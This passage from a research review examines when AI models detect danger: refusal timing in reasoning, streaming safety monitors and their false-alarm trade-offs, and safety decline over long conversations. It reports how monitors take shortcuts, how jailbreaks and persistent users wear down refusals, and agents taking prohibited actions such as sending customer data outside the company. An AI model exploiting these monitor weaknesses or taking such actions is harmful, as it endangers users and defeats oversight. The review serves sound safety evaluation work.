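A model that responds immediately has to start either refusing or answering in its first few words. A reasoning model can also detect danger or revise its decision in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five chains of thought for each request, and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain were much more alike than answers to the same request from different chains, which suggests that the models had not settled whether to refuse before reasoning. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain made the outcome almost certain.

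The researchers took requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, then regenerated its reasoning from successive sentences to find where the outcome was settled. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. For one request about identity theft, an opening that described someone asking the question led to refusal in all 15 trials, while a similar opening that considered how the crime might be done led to nearly full compliance. With GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

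So a model that writes a chain of thought does not necessarily deliberate. In the imitating model, the first sentence of reasoning seems to play much the same role as the first words of an answer under shallow alignment.

Other models become less likely to refuse just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate at each token how likely a model was to refuse. In several reasoning models with poor safety records, the estimate rose during the reasoning and stayed about as high as in well-trained models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, the fixed formatting that closes the reasoning. Models with better safety records, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

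The probe's training examples compared refusals of harmful requests with normal answers to harmless ones, so it may have detected a harmful subject as much as an intention to refuse. The researchers also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they weakened these heads, the models refused far more often, and in poorly aligned models the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that something in these models was suppressing a refusal they could otherwise give.

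The models also refused more often when the researchers cut their reasoning short, so longer reasoning isn't always safer. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of labeled reasoning, includes a category that may help explain why, in which a model writes that it should refuse and then argues for complying instead. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch those cases, but it would probably miss a drop like the one Yin and colleagues found, which happens after the last word of reasoning.

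Some developers now train models to assess a request in writing before answering it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment, then a decision, then the answer. The KL divergence between versions of the model with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The decision is less fragile than a refusal phrase because it is based on a written assessment. But the two versions write the rest of the answer almost identically, so the training probably adds little protection if the danger first appears in that part.

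### Newer models and a better test

Newer models seem better at acting on danger. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models records of an AI agent partway through seriously harmful behavior, such as sabotaging research, presented as the model's own earlier actions. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the behavior in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, well above the rates for older models. But they rarely said that the earlier actions had been wrong, so an operator watching for such an admission would have missed most of the cases where the models stopped.

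Under similar pressure, a smaller model was affected by harmful examples but did not imitate them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in a conversation as if Qwen3.5-9B had written the answers. With reasoning switched on, the model then answered 194 medical questions, none of them harmfully. It left another 46 unanswered because it was still reasoning when it reached its token limit, which never happened when the earlier exchanges were correct.

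These results are hard to compare with Gemma's near-zero refusal rate. The newer tests used agents' actions or complete earlier replies, whereas Gemma had to stop mid-answer. All of them also used text the model had not written, and some models can tell. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the agent records, it said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages were not its own. A model might reject someone else's harmful plan more readily than one it had drifted into itself.

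This may matter less than it first appears. On a separate set of questions about ethics and AI behavior, the researchers inserted reasoning that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual view. The model returned to its usual view 86.8% of the time, although it was barely better than chance at detecting that the reasoning was not its own. It often treated the inserted argument as its own mistake. Recognizing text as foreign and rejecting it seem largely separate, but it is uncertain whether the same holds for harmful answers that a model reaches by itself.

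A more decisive test would use harmful answers that current frontier models wrote themselves, without inserted text. Such answers are rare, but Angell and colleagues showed that models that usually answer safely will produce some if researchers collect enough answers. *Self-ReSET* (2026) already trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, so such material can be obtained. The test would need answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful late, along with harmless answers on the same subjects to measure false alarms.

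For each answer, researchers could record the activations at ordinary tokens, ask a fresh copy of the model whether the text so far is harmful, and check whether the original model changes course unprompted. If it usually does so soon after the text becomes harmful, the model can largely be trusted. If the activations change but the answer continues, developers need to train the model to act or attach a probe that can stop it. If only the fresh copy flags the text, the model has to be interrupted before it detects the harm. If the copy doesn't flag it either, detection has to come from a monitor with different training or more information. Developers are best placed to run the whole test on commercial models, because outside researchers rarely have access to the activations.

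## How early can an unfinished answer be judged, and how many false alarms result?

An answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Lenin and colleagues use this example to explain a dilemma every streaming monitor faces. Stopping the answer at this point will sometimes cut off a harmless chemistry lesson, but if the monitor waits until the danger is plain, the user may already have read the first steps.

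Better training can't remove all of these errors. Suppose 60% of the answers that open in a certain way turn out to be harmful. Even a monitor that estimates this risk perfectly will be wrong in 40% of cases if it stops them all at the opening, and in 60% if it lets them all continue. It can distinguish the harmful answers from the harmless ones only by reading further.

### Predicting how an answer will continue

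Monitors such as Qwen3Guard-Stream learn to find the point where the text has become unsafe. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained StreamGuard to forecast whether the text will become harmful. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, so a monitor that detects harmful text may pass them. StreamGuard should give them a high score because most of the likely continuations are harmful.

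To create StreamGuard's training data, four language models each continued the same unfinished answer four times. A judge model scored the 16 continuations for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. ProbGuard similarly estimates risk from continuations, but StreamGuard needs them only during training.

The researchers also tried training on the highest or the lowest of the 16 scores. They measured timing on the 813 marked answers that Zhao and colleagues used for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and they measured false alarms on harmless answers that contain alarming words.

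| Score StreamGuard learned to predict | Stopped by the end of the unsafe sentence | Stopped later | Never stopped | Harmless answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest of the 16 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of the 16 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the worst continuation stopped more harmful answers in time than training on the average, but it also flagged about 1.5 times as many harmless ones.

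*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prediction to cancel mistaken stops. A monitor may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even in an answer about preventing overdoses. In FreoStream, a fast monitor labels every token. When it flags one as unsafe, a second copy of the same small model, with some extra trained weights, summarizes how the answer will probably continue and reasons about the whole answer. The software stops the answer only if the second copy also judges it unsafe.

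For training, GPT-4o predicted how shortened answers would continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the predictions with the real continuations, and the researchers discarded the poor matches.

With GPT-4o writing the answers, FreoStream wrongly refused 7.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 28.7% without its prediction step. Jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often with the step, 12.5% of the time compared with 12.0% without it. A larger monitor offers some of the same benefit without making predictions. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly refused 11.4% of the same requests, but jailbreaks got past it 24.0% of the time.

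The second verdict can only cancel a stop, so it cannot catch harm that the fast monitor missed. A mistaken prediction could also release a harmful answer. The answer continues while the second copy reasons, which can take up to 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured wrong refusals, successful attacks and total running time, so their results don't show how much harmful text a user might read before the second verdict. Holding back the text until then would prevent this exposure, but the user would see a pause.

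### How much of an answer a monitor needs

A fairly short opening may be enough to judge most answers. Mishra and colleagues gave five classifiers the first 10% of each answer, then 20%, and so on. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless answers across all thresholds. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on full answers. Four of the five had made most of that gain by 10%.

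Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that checks an answer repeatedly and stops it, so they could not count how many safe answers it would cut off. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), earlier work on AI agents found that even monitors with strong ranking scores could give poor first alerts when few false alarms were allowed.

The result also depends on where harm usually begins. In 91% of Kavumba and colleagues' 813 timing examples, the unsafe sentence was the first one. All 813 answers were unsafe, so a monitor that stopped every answer at the first token would have got a perfect timing score. Such a monitor would score badly in the table's false-alarm column, but neither measure includes many answers that turn harmful late.

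To check the timing of monitors, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had annotators mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers. Two monitors, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, tended to stop answers before that token. Fang and colleagues suggest that the monitors were reacting to isolated keywords. Stopping early does no harm if the answer is about to become dangerous, but a monitor that reacts to the wrong evidence will also stop answers that would have stayed safe.

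### A monitor that judged the request

HaloGuard 2.0 provides the clearest example of a monitor responding to the wrong evidence. Lenin and colleagues built it on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At each token of an answer, it uses the request and the text so far to estimate the probability that the answer has become unsafe.

Its first training set contained 478,532 answers, and 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. A monitor can do well on such data by learning which requests tend to receive harmful answers, without learning to find the point where an answer becomes harmful.

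To see whether this had happened, Lenin and colleagues made 332 matched pairs, each with two answers to the same request, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The monitor handled a pair correctly if it flagged only the harmful answer. Since both answers followed the same request, the monitor could not use the request to tell them apart.

After the first round of training, the monitor judged both answers correctly in 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Flipping a fair coin separately for each answer would get 25% of the pairs right. The monitor did worse than that because it usually treated the two answers alike.

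In 86% of pairs, the monitor gave the safe and harmful answers the same verdict, which suggests that it was judging the request. The timing also suggests this, since its first flag on the harmful answers typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Lenin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the fact that it never flagged only the safe answer, but this is weaker evidence because a perfect monitor would never make that error either. In a later version, more than a third of the false alarms on public test sets came within the first three tokens, when the answer had almost no content.

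### Teaching the monitor to read the answer

Lenin and colleagues then built a second training set of 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. They examined the monitor's mistakes, removed cases where the test label was wrong or reflected a different safety policy, and generated new examples of the remaining kinds of error. Every safe answer was paired with an unsafe answer to the same request, similar in wording and length. About half of the unsafe answers began safely. For these, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm started.

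The twins were necessary. In an earlier attempt, the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false-alarm rate, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the monitor began to classify whole subjects as safe.

Another early version of the data used different language models to write the safe and unsafe answers in each matched pair. The monitor's score on these pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its score on public test sets barely changed. The monitor may have learned to recognize which model had written an answer. In the final data, the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

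The released monitor averages the weights of the original model and a copy trained further on the new data. Lenin and colleagues compared it with the original using F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across 12,347 answers from six public test sets, 84.1% of the released monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 80.5% of the harmful answers (its recall). Together these give an F1 score of about 82.3. Macro F1, which averages the scores from the six test sets so that each set counts equally, rose from 72.8 to 83.6. False alarms fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912.

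The monitor still flagged 14.3% of the safe answers in these deliberately difficult tests and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because the new training data was based partly on errors from the same six test sets. The researchers removed exact copies and close variants of the test answers, but the new examples could still have prepared the monitor for the kinds of cases in those sets.

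Averaging the two models also reduced detection of late harm. In an earlier round of this work, the further-trained copy caught 72.6% of the harmful answers in the matched-pair set, while the averaged model caught 47.6%, even though the averaged model had the higher macro F1 (81.0 versus 76.3). Lenin and colleagues do not give a matched-pair score for the released monitor, so its higher F1 is not evidence that it now handles most pairs correctly.

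### What other monitors' scores may hide

The original HaloGuard 2.0 model failed 86% of the matched pairs, but its macro F1 across six test sets was 72.8, higher than the 68.9 of the much larger Llama Guard 4. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect a change in the answer.

Lenin and colleagues ran the matched-pair test only on their own models, so it is unclear how many other monitors have this problem. The Streaming Content Monitor could have it, because few of the harmful answers in its data followed a harmless request. The early stops that Fang and colleagues observed are also consistent with a monitor that relies on the request, but keywords in the answer could also cause them.

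Classifiers of finished answers can take a similar shortcut. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that some of the seven classifiers it tested on Chinese-language answers relied on the apparent task or the user's intent more than on the answer's content. One of them, PolyGuard, flagged more than 98% of the safe answers to three kinds of role-play request.

Some public tests partly expose the shortcut. HaloGuard 2.0 improved most on the two sets that contain many safe answers to alarming requests, by 17.4 and 13.0 points. A monitor that does not receive the request, like Anthropic's older answer classifier, cannot use the shortcut.

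### Turning scores into a stop

A monitor produces a stream of scores, so it needs a rule for when to stop the answer. HaloGuard 2.0 stops at the first token where either condition holds:

score(t) ≥ 0.975, or score(t − 1) ≥ 0.70 and score(t) ≥ 0.70

Suppose the scores are 0.20, 0.72, 0.65, 0.74 and 0.81. The second score is above 0.70, but the third falls below it, so the count starts again. The fourth and fifth are both above 0.70, so the monitor stops the answer at the fifth token. A simple threshold of 0.70 would have stopped it at the second.

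Requiring two high scores in a row prevents a brief spike from stopping a harmless answer, while the higher threshold lets the monitor stop a harmful answer that is only one token long. The multilingual version requires three scores in a row of at least 0.675, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens. Few test sets contain such short harmful answers, so this weakness would hardly affect its F1.

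Neither version can take back harmful tokens the user saw before the stop. For the most serious dangers, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it.

### Many checks, many chances for a false alarm

Checking an answer at every token multiplies the opportunities for error. As an illustration, suppose each check of a safe answer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the answer has 300 tokens, and the checks are independent of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

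1 − (1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 0.26

A monitor that is wrong once in a thousand checks would stop about a quarter of safe answers of this length. To stop only 1% of them, it could be wrong only about once in 30,000 checks.

Real checks are not independent, because each one covers almost the same text as the last. If all 300 checks always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would remain 0.1%. For most monitors, the chance is probably between that figure and the one for independent checks.

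Dependence between checks also weakens the rule requiring two high scores in a row. With independent checks, that rule would reduce the 26% chance of a wrongful stop in the example to about 0.03%. But if half of all false flags were immediately followed by another, the rule would only halve the chance of a wrongful stop, from about 14% to about 7%.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of repeated checks using StreamSafe, their own test set, in which many answers include the model's written reasoning. Three classifiers designed for finished text did very well on completed answers, but when they judged the text after every sentence, they wrongly stopped about half of the safe answers.

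| Monitor | F1 on finished answers | Safe answers flagged at some point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (version for finished text) | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| SentGuard | 98.7 | About 5% |

Repeated checking is only part of the reason for the false alarms, because these classifiers had not learned to judge unfinished answers. SentGuard checked just as often, but it had an advantage on this test because it had trained on partial answers from the same dataset. Still, an operator who chose a streaming monitor by its F1 on finished answers could stop nearly half of the safe answers.

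### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator can instead set the threshold by counting false alarms over whole answers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to keep an average error rate below a chosen limit. Their system, CRC Monitor, takes scores from any safety classifier. High scores mean the text seems safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold, λ.

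The operator first collects n safe answers and counts a false alarm whenever any score in an answer falls below λ. This count already includes the effect of repeated checks and of any dependence between them. CRC Monitor then uses the highest λ for which:

n/(n + 1) × (observed false-alarm rate) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The extra term makes the threshold slightly stricter, because a rate measured on a limited sample may be too low by chance. If k of the n safe answers cause a false alarm, the condition simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 199 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, or 4.5%. To promise a limit of 0.1%, the operator would need at least 999 safe answers, and with exactly 999, none could cause a false alarm.

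The guarantee holds on average over the samples an operator might have collected, so the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold can still exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it usually needs more examples and catches fewer harmful answers.

Both versions require the calibration examples to resemble the traffic the monitor will process. If an operator calibrates on short factual questions and then uses the monitor for long conversations about grief, the guarantee no longer applies.

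A limit on false alarms also does not limit misses. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the work, gives results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. CRC Monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful single answers using scores from the Streaming Content Monitor. Among conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, it caught only 32% of the harmful ones using scores from Llama Guard. A more complex method that uses the whole history of scores caught 54% of them, but it raised the alarm much later. Both methods would be of little practical use at the 20% limit, since few operators could accept stopping one safe conversation in five.

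Operators can use the same method to limit misses instead, but then the false-alarm rate may rise. Setting the threshold well cannot make up for poor scores. In a test on mathematical errors, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the outside classifier with the probabilities the model had given its own words. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of errors detected fell from over 90% to around 50%.

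### When danger is rare

Even when a monitor's false-alarm rate is low, most of its alarms can be false if few people are in danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the same share of users are at risk, and that a monitor detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

Among 100,000 users, 150 would be at risk, and the monitor would flag about 142 of them. It would also flag about 998 of the 99,850 who were not at risk. Only one flag in eight would be correct:

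142.5 / (142.5 + 998.5) ≈ 0.125

Catching every harmful answer would raise the share of correct flags only from 12.5% to 13.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 59%. This problem is hard to see in public test sets because they contain so many harmful answers. In the six sets used for HaloGuard 2.0, nearly half the answers are harmful.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the 1% applies to each user or to each message. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of messages, its errors were independent, and each user sent 30 messages, about 26% of the users who were not at risk would be flagged at least once. If it still detected 95% of at-risk users, only about one in 180 flagged users would be at risk.

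Whether one correct flag in eight is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the assistant only asks how the person is feeling, seven unnecessary questions may be acceptable to reach one person in danger, but seven unnecessary calls to the police would not be. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for asking a gentle question, a higher one for stopping an answer, and the highest for alerting another person.

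A second check can also remove many of the false alarms. In the same example, suppose a second reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. About 135 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain, so nearly three in four would be correct. The two checks together would detect 90% of the people at risk, compared with 95% for the first check alone.

That calculation assumes the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. FreoStream's two checks use the same model, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. A human reviewer or a different model would probably be more independent, though the same missing context might mislead them too.

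Monitors can help choose which cases to refer for further review. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested ResponseGuard, a classifier for text and images whose scores indicate how confident it is. When it referred the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. About five-sixths of its errors were therefore in the half it referred. Half of all traffic is far too much for people to read, but a stronger model could review those cases first, as in Anthropic's two-stage design.

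### What would settle where to set the threshold

The choice of threshold depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an answer will become harmful, F the cost of stopping a harmless answer and M the cost of letting a harmful one continue. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and continuing has an expected cost of p × M. The operator should stop the answer when:

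p > F / (F + M)

If letting a harmful answer continue is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, a monitor should stop the answer when the probability of harm reaches about 2%, compared with 50% if the two errors are equally bad. Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard 2.0's thresholds for their F1, which counts misses and false alarms equally. F1 is convenient for comparing monitors, but few operators would consider a missed weapons recipe and an interrupted chemistry lesson equally bad.

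The formula assumes that the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities and that the operator must decide immediately. If the software can hold back the next sentence while the monitor scores it, waiting provides more evidence and adds only a short delay. A longer buffer may therefore ease the trade-off between early detection and false alarms more than a better threshold would.

How serious each kind of error is remains a matter of judgment, and it differs between a children's tutor and a tool for toxicologists. The error rates can be measured, but the measurements have to use ordinary traffic and cover whole answers or conversations. An operator could run the monitor without letting it block anything, as Anthropic has done, and have people review a sample of the flags to estimate how many were correct.

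Misses are much harder to count. In the earlier example, the monitor would miss about seven or eight people at risk in every 100,000 users. To find 100 misses by random sampling, reviewers would have to check about 1.3 million unflagged users. Reviewing more of the cases that scored just below the threshold would be more efficient, but it would overlook people whose messages received very low scores. Matched pairs can partly solve this problem, because researchers already know which answers in them are harmful and where the harm begins.

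The operator would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a test that compares a probe's false-alarm rate on the same harmless examples before and after an update, with the threshold fixed. The probe counts as damaged if the rate has at least doubled or at least halved. A fall isn't necessarily an improvement, because the probe may also have stopped responding to danger.

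## Does detection get worse as conversations grow longer?

A longer conversation gives an assistant more evidence about the user, but it also gives a persistent user more chances to overcome a refusal, and ordinary talk can make an early warning sign easy to miss. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Controlled experiments partly support this, though some suggest the opposite, and most of them change several things besides length.

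### When the user keeps pushing

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the steepest decline. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building a weapon. A simulated user kept pressing for an answer. A second copy of the same model played the user, so both sides were equally capable. Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

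Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting messages from both sides, starting with the request at depth 0, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they generated two versions of every message and followed all 2,048 resulting paths. For the longer test, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
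| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to 31% by the 51st. About seven-tenths of the decline came within six replies, before most people would call the conversation long.

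The simulated user's messages grew milder, and after depth 30 to 40 Llama Guard rated about half or more of them safe for much of the conversation, but the assistant's replies continued to deteriorate. The replies must therefore have depended on more than the wording of the latest message. However, a message such as "and what comes after that?" can look harmless on its own and still pursue the original goal.

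The test used only two requests, three fairly small models and one automatic judge. The judge may have rated late replies more harshly because of the hostile conversation around them. The simulated user continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures for depth 101 include failures that began much earlier. The danger was plain from the first message, and the models nearly always handled that message safely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models stop acting on a danger than that they stop detecting it.

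*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in failures among tool-using agents, which are models that can act on files, messages and databases. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of a sales report, then asks for individual customers' records, claims that a manager has approved this, and finally asks the agent to send the data outside the company. Each request builds on the last, and the agent has to notice when one is no longer allowed.

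Researchers tested 13 models with limits of one, four and eight turns, and with no turn limit. GPT-4o took a prohibited action in 5%, 11%, 17% and 22% of cases respectively. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model tested, rose from 0% to 2%.

These totals would rise even if the agents didn't get worse, because each extra turn is another chance to fail, just as each extra check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. With a constant risk of 2% per turn, 26% of conversations would contain a failure after 15 turns. GPT-4o's risk per turn seems to have fallen from 5% at the first turn to about 2% up to the eighth and about 1% after that, assuming that full conversations lasted 15 turns, which is close to the benchmark's average. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o became more careful, because the cases that were easiest to attack would have failed first, leaving the harder ones.

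Asif and colleagues also looked at when failures occurred in 16 unsafe conversations. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by the 11th, and the last failed at the 19th. Sixteen conversations are too few to establish a typical delay, and in the other test, several models took prohibited actions within a single turn.

The clearest result is that every model failed more often when the simulated user could see the agent's replies and adapt to them. Failure rates were 1.6 to 4 times higher than when the user could not see the replies, rising from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the danger in a long hostile conversation seems to come from how the user exploits the extra turns.

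### Four courses a conversation can take

Mental health conversations do not all deteriorate in the same way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each combination three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

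The average risk score rose as conversations went on, and it rose faster when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. But the conversations fell into four groups based on how their scores changed. In the first group, the risk stayed low throughout. In the second, it rose gradually, and in the third, it jumped after the first turn and stayed high. In the fourth, it rose and then fell, so a chatbot can recover within the same conversation.

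Scores also varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest and therefore best possible score. GPT-5 was next with 3.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though xAI's Grok was an exception.

Weilnhammer and colleagues designed the audit to provoke failures, so the simulated users probably became more demanding as they adapted to each chatbot's responses. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user flagged a failure by the chatbot. Stopping at a failure puts high scores at the end of a conversation, which may make the average rise look steeper.

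### When each message adds evidence

In some experiments, detection improved or held steady as the conversation went on. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, in an order that varied between clients. The therapists then recorded whether each of the model's 829 replies named the risk, offered specific help or invited the client to keep talking.

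The odds that a reply named the risk rose by a factor of 1.62 roughly every two turns. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) When a client mentioned past suicidal thoughts in the first message, the estimated chance that the model named the risk was only 27%, which means odds of 0.37. If the same disclosure came six turns later, the odds would be about:

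0.37 × 1.62 × 1.62 × 1.62 ≈ 1.57

This corresponds to a probability of 61%. The model was more likely to detect the same kind of disclosure when it followed other warning signs. But someone who mentioned past suicidal thoughts in their first message and then left would probably have received a reply that did not mention them.

The model named the risk more often but did not invite more discussion of it. After a disclosure of past self-injury, the estimated chance that the model would invite the person to continue fell from about 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh. Judd and colleagues warn that a person may experience this withdrawal as rejection.

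The study tested only one model, and every message added an explicit risk factor, so conversation length and evidence of risk increased together. The result is good evidence that accumulating signs can help a model detect risk, but it does not show what would happen if the extra messages were about something else.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a layered system made by their company, Sword Health. A small classifier reads each new message with all earlier turns. A reasoning model then checks anything the classifier flags, to rule out figures of speech and past events that pose no current risk. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its reply.

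Psychologists labeled 400 simulated conversations for the detection test. The system caught 92% of the conversations the psychologists considered dangerous and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. The table gives its detection rates by conversation length.

| Length | Conversations | Self-harm detected | Harm to others detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10 turns | 109 | 87% | 97% |
| 11 to 18 turns | 244 | 91% | 91% |
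| 19 turns or more | 47 | 100% | 86% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the longest group was too small to support a conclusion. The slight fall in detection of harm to others may be due to chance. The scores are also for whole conversations, and a longer conversation presumably gives the system more chances to catch the danger. Still, the results don't show a steep fall like the one Salmani and Lewis found.

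The protocol also improved the replies. Based on psychologists' ratings, GPT-5-chat would respond appropriately to danger an estimated 89% of the time with the protocol and 63% without it. For Qwen3.5-27B, the estimates were 88% and 28%.

### The same signs, together or apart

In the experiments above, conversation length changes along with pressure or evidence. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) kept length and evidence fixed and changed only where in the conversation the evidence appeared.

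The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write a conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the mildest depression scenario, for example, the user apologizes for being slow because of poor sleep. In one version, all five signs came in the 21st message. In the other, the user mentioned one sign in each of the 1st, 6th, 11th, 16th and 21st messages.

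Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario needed. In the mildest, the assistant had to gently suggest seeking support, while in the most serious it had to put the user's safety before the task. Their expectations stayed the same when the signs were scattered, except that one worker accepted a weaker reply in one scenario. The table shows how often each model's reply to the 21st message met the standard.

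| Model | Signs together | Signs scattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions had 21 turns, so length cannot explain these gaps. Four of the models sometimes responded well when the signs appeared together, but hardly ever when the user scattered them through ordinary requests. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of the scattered conversations, compared with 1% of those where the signs appeared together. The Claude models' performance dropped much less, so a large drop is not inevitable.

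The scattered version separated the signs from one another and also moved four of the five out of the newest message. A model may respond mainly to whatever the user has just written. Peart and colleagues summarize an experiment on suicide risk by Liu and colleagues, in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received each message separately, 50.0% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when one prompt combined them. Having the earlier messages available helped only a little. However, the combined prompt also told the assistants to consider every statement, which may have made much of the difference.

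The scoring may also exaggerate the gaps. Peart and colleagues judged only the reply to the 21st message, so a model that suggested seeing a doctor after the 11th message but did not repeat the advice got no credit. They also tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the developers' standing instructions or other safeguards.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had weighted by importance. The models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in longer conversations, almost all of which had just three user messages. This comparison has a similar problem. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding criteria, so Rein and colleagues do not attribute the gap to length.

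They too scored only the final reply. They checked the earlier replies in a sample of conversations where the model had recognized the crisis but left out help that the clinicians wanted. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had suggested a way to reach human help in an earlier reply but not in the final one. Some apparent failures late in a conversation may therefore mean only that the model didn't repeat good advice.

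### Why later replies may be worse

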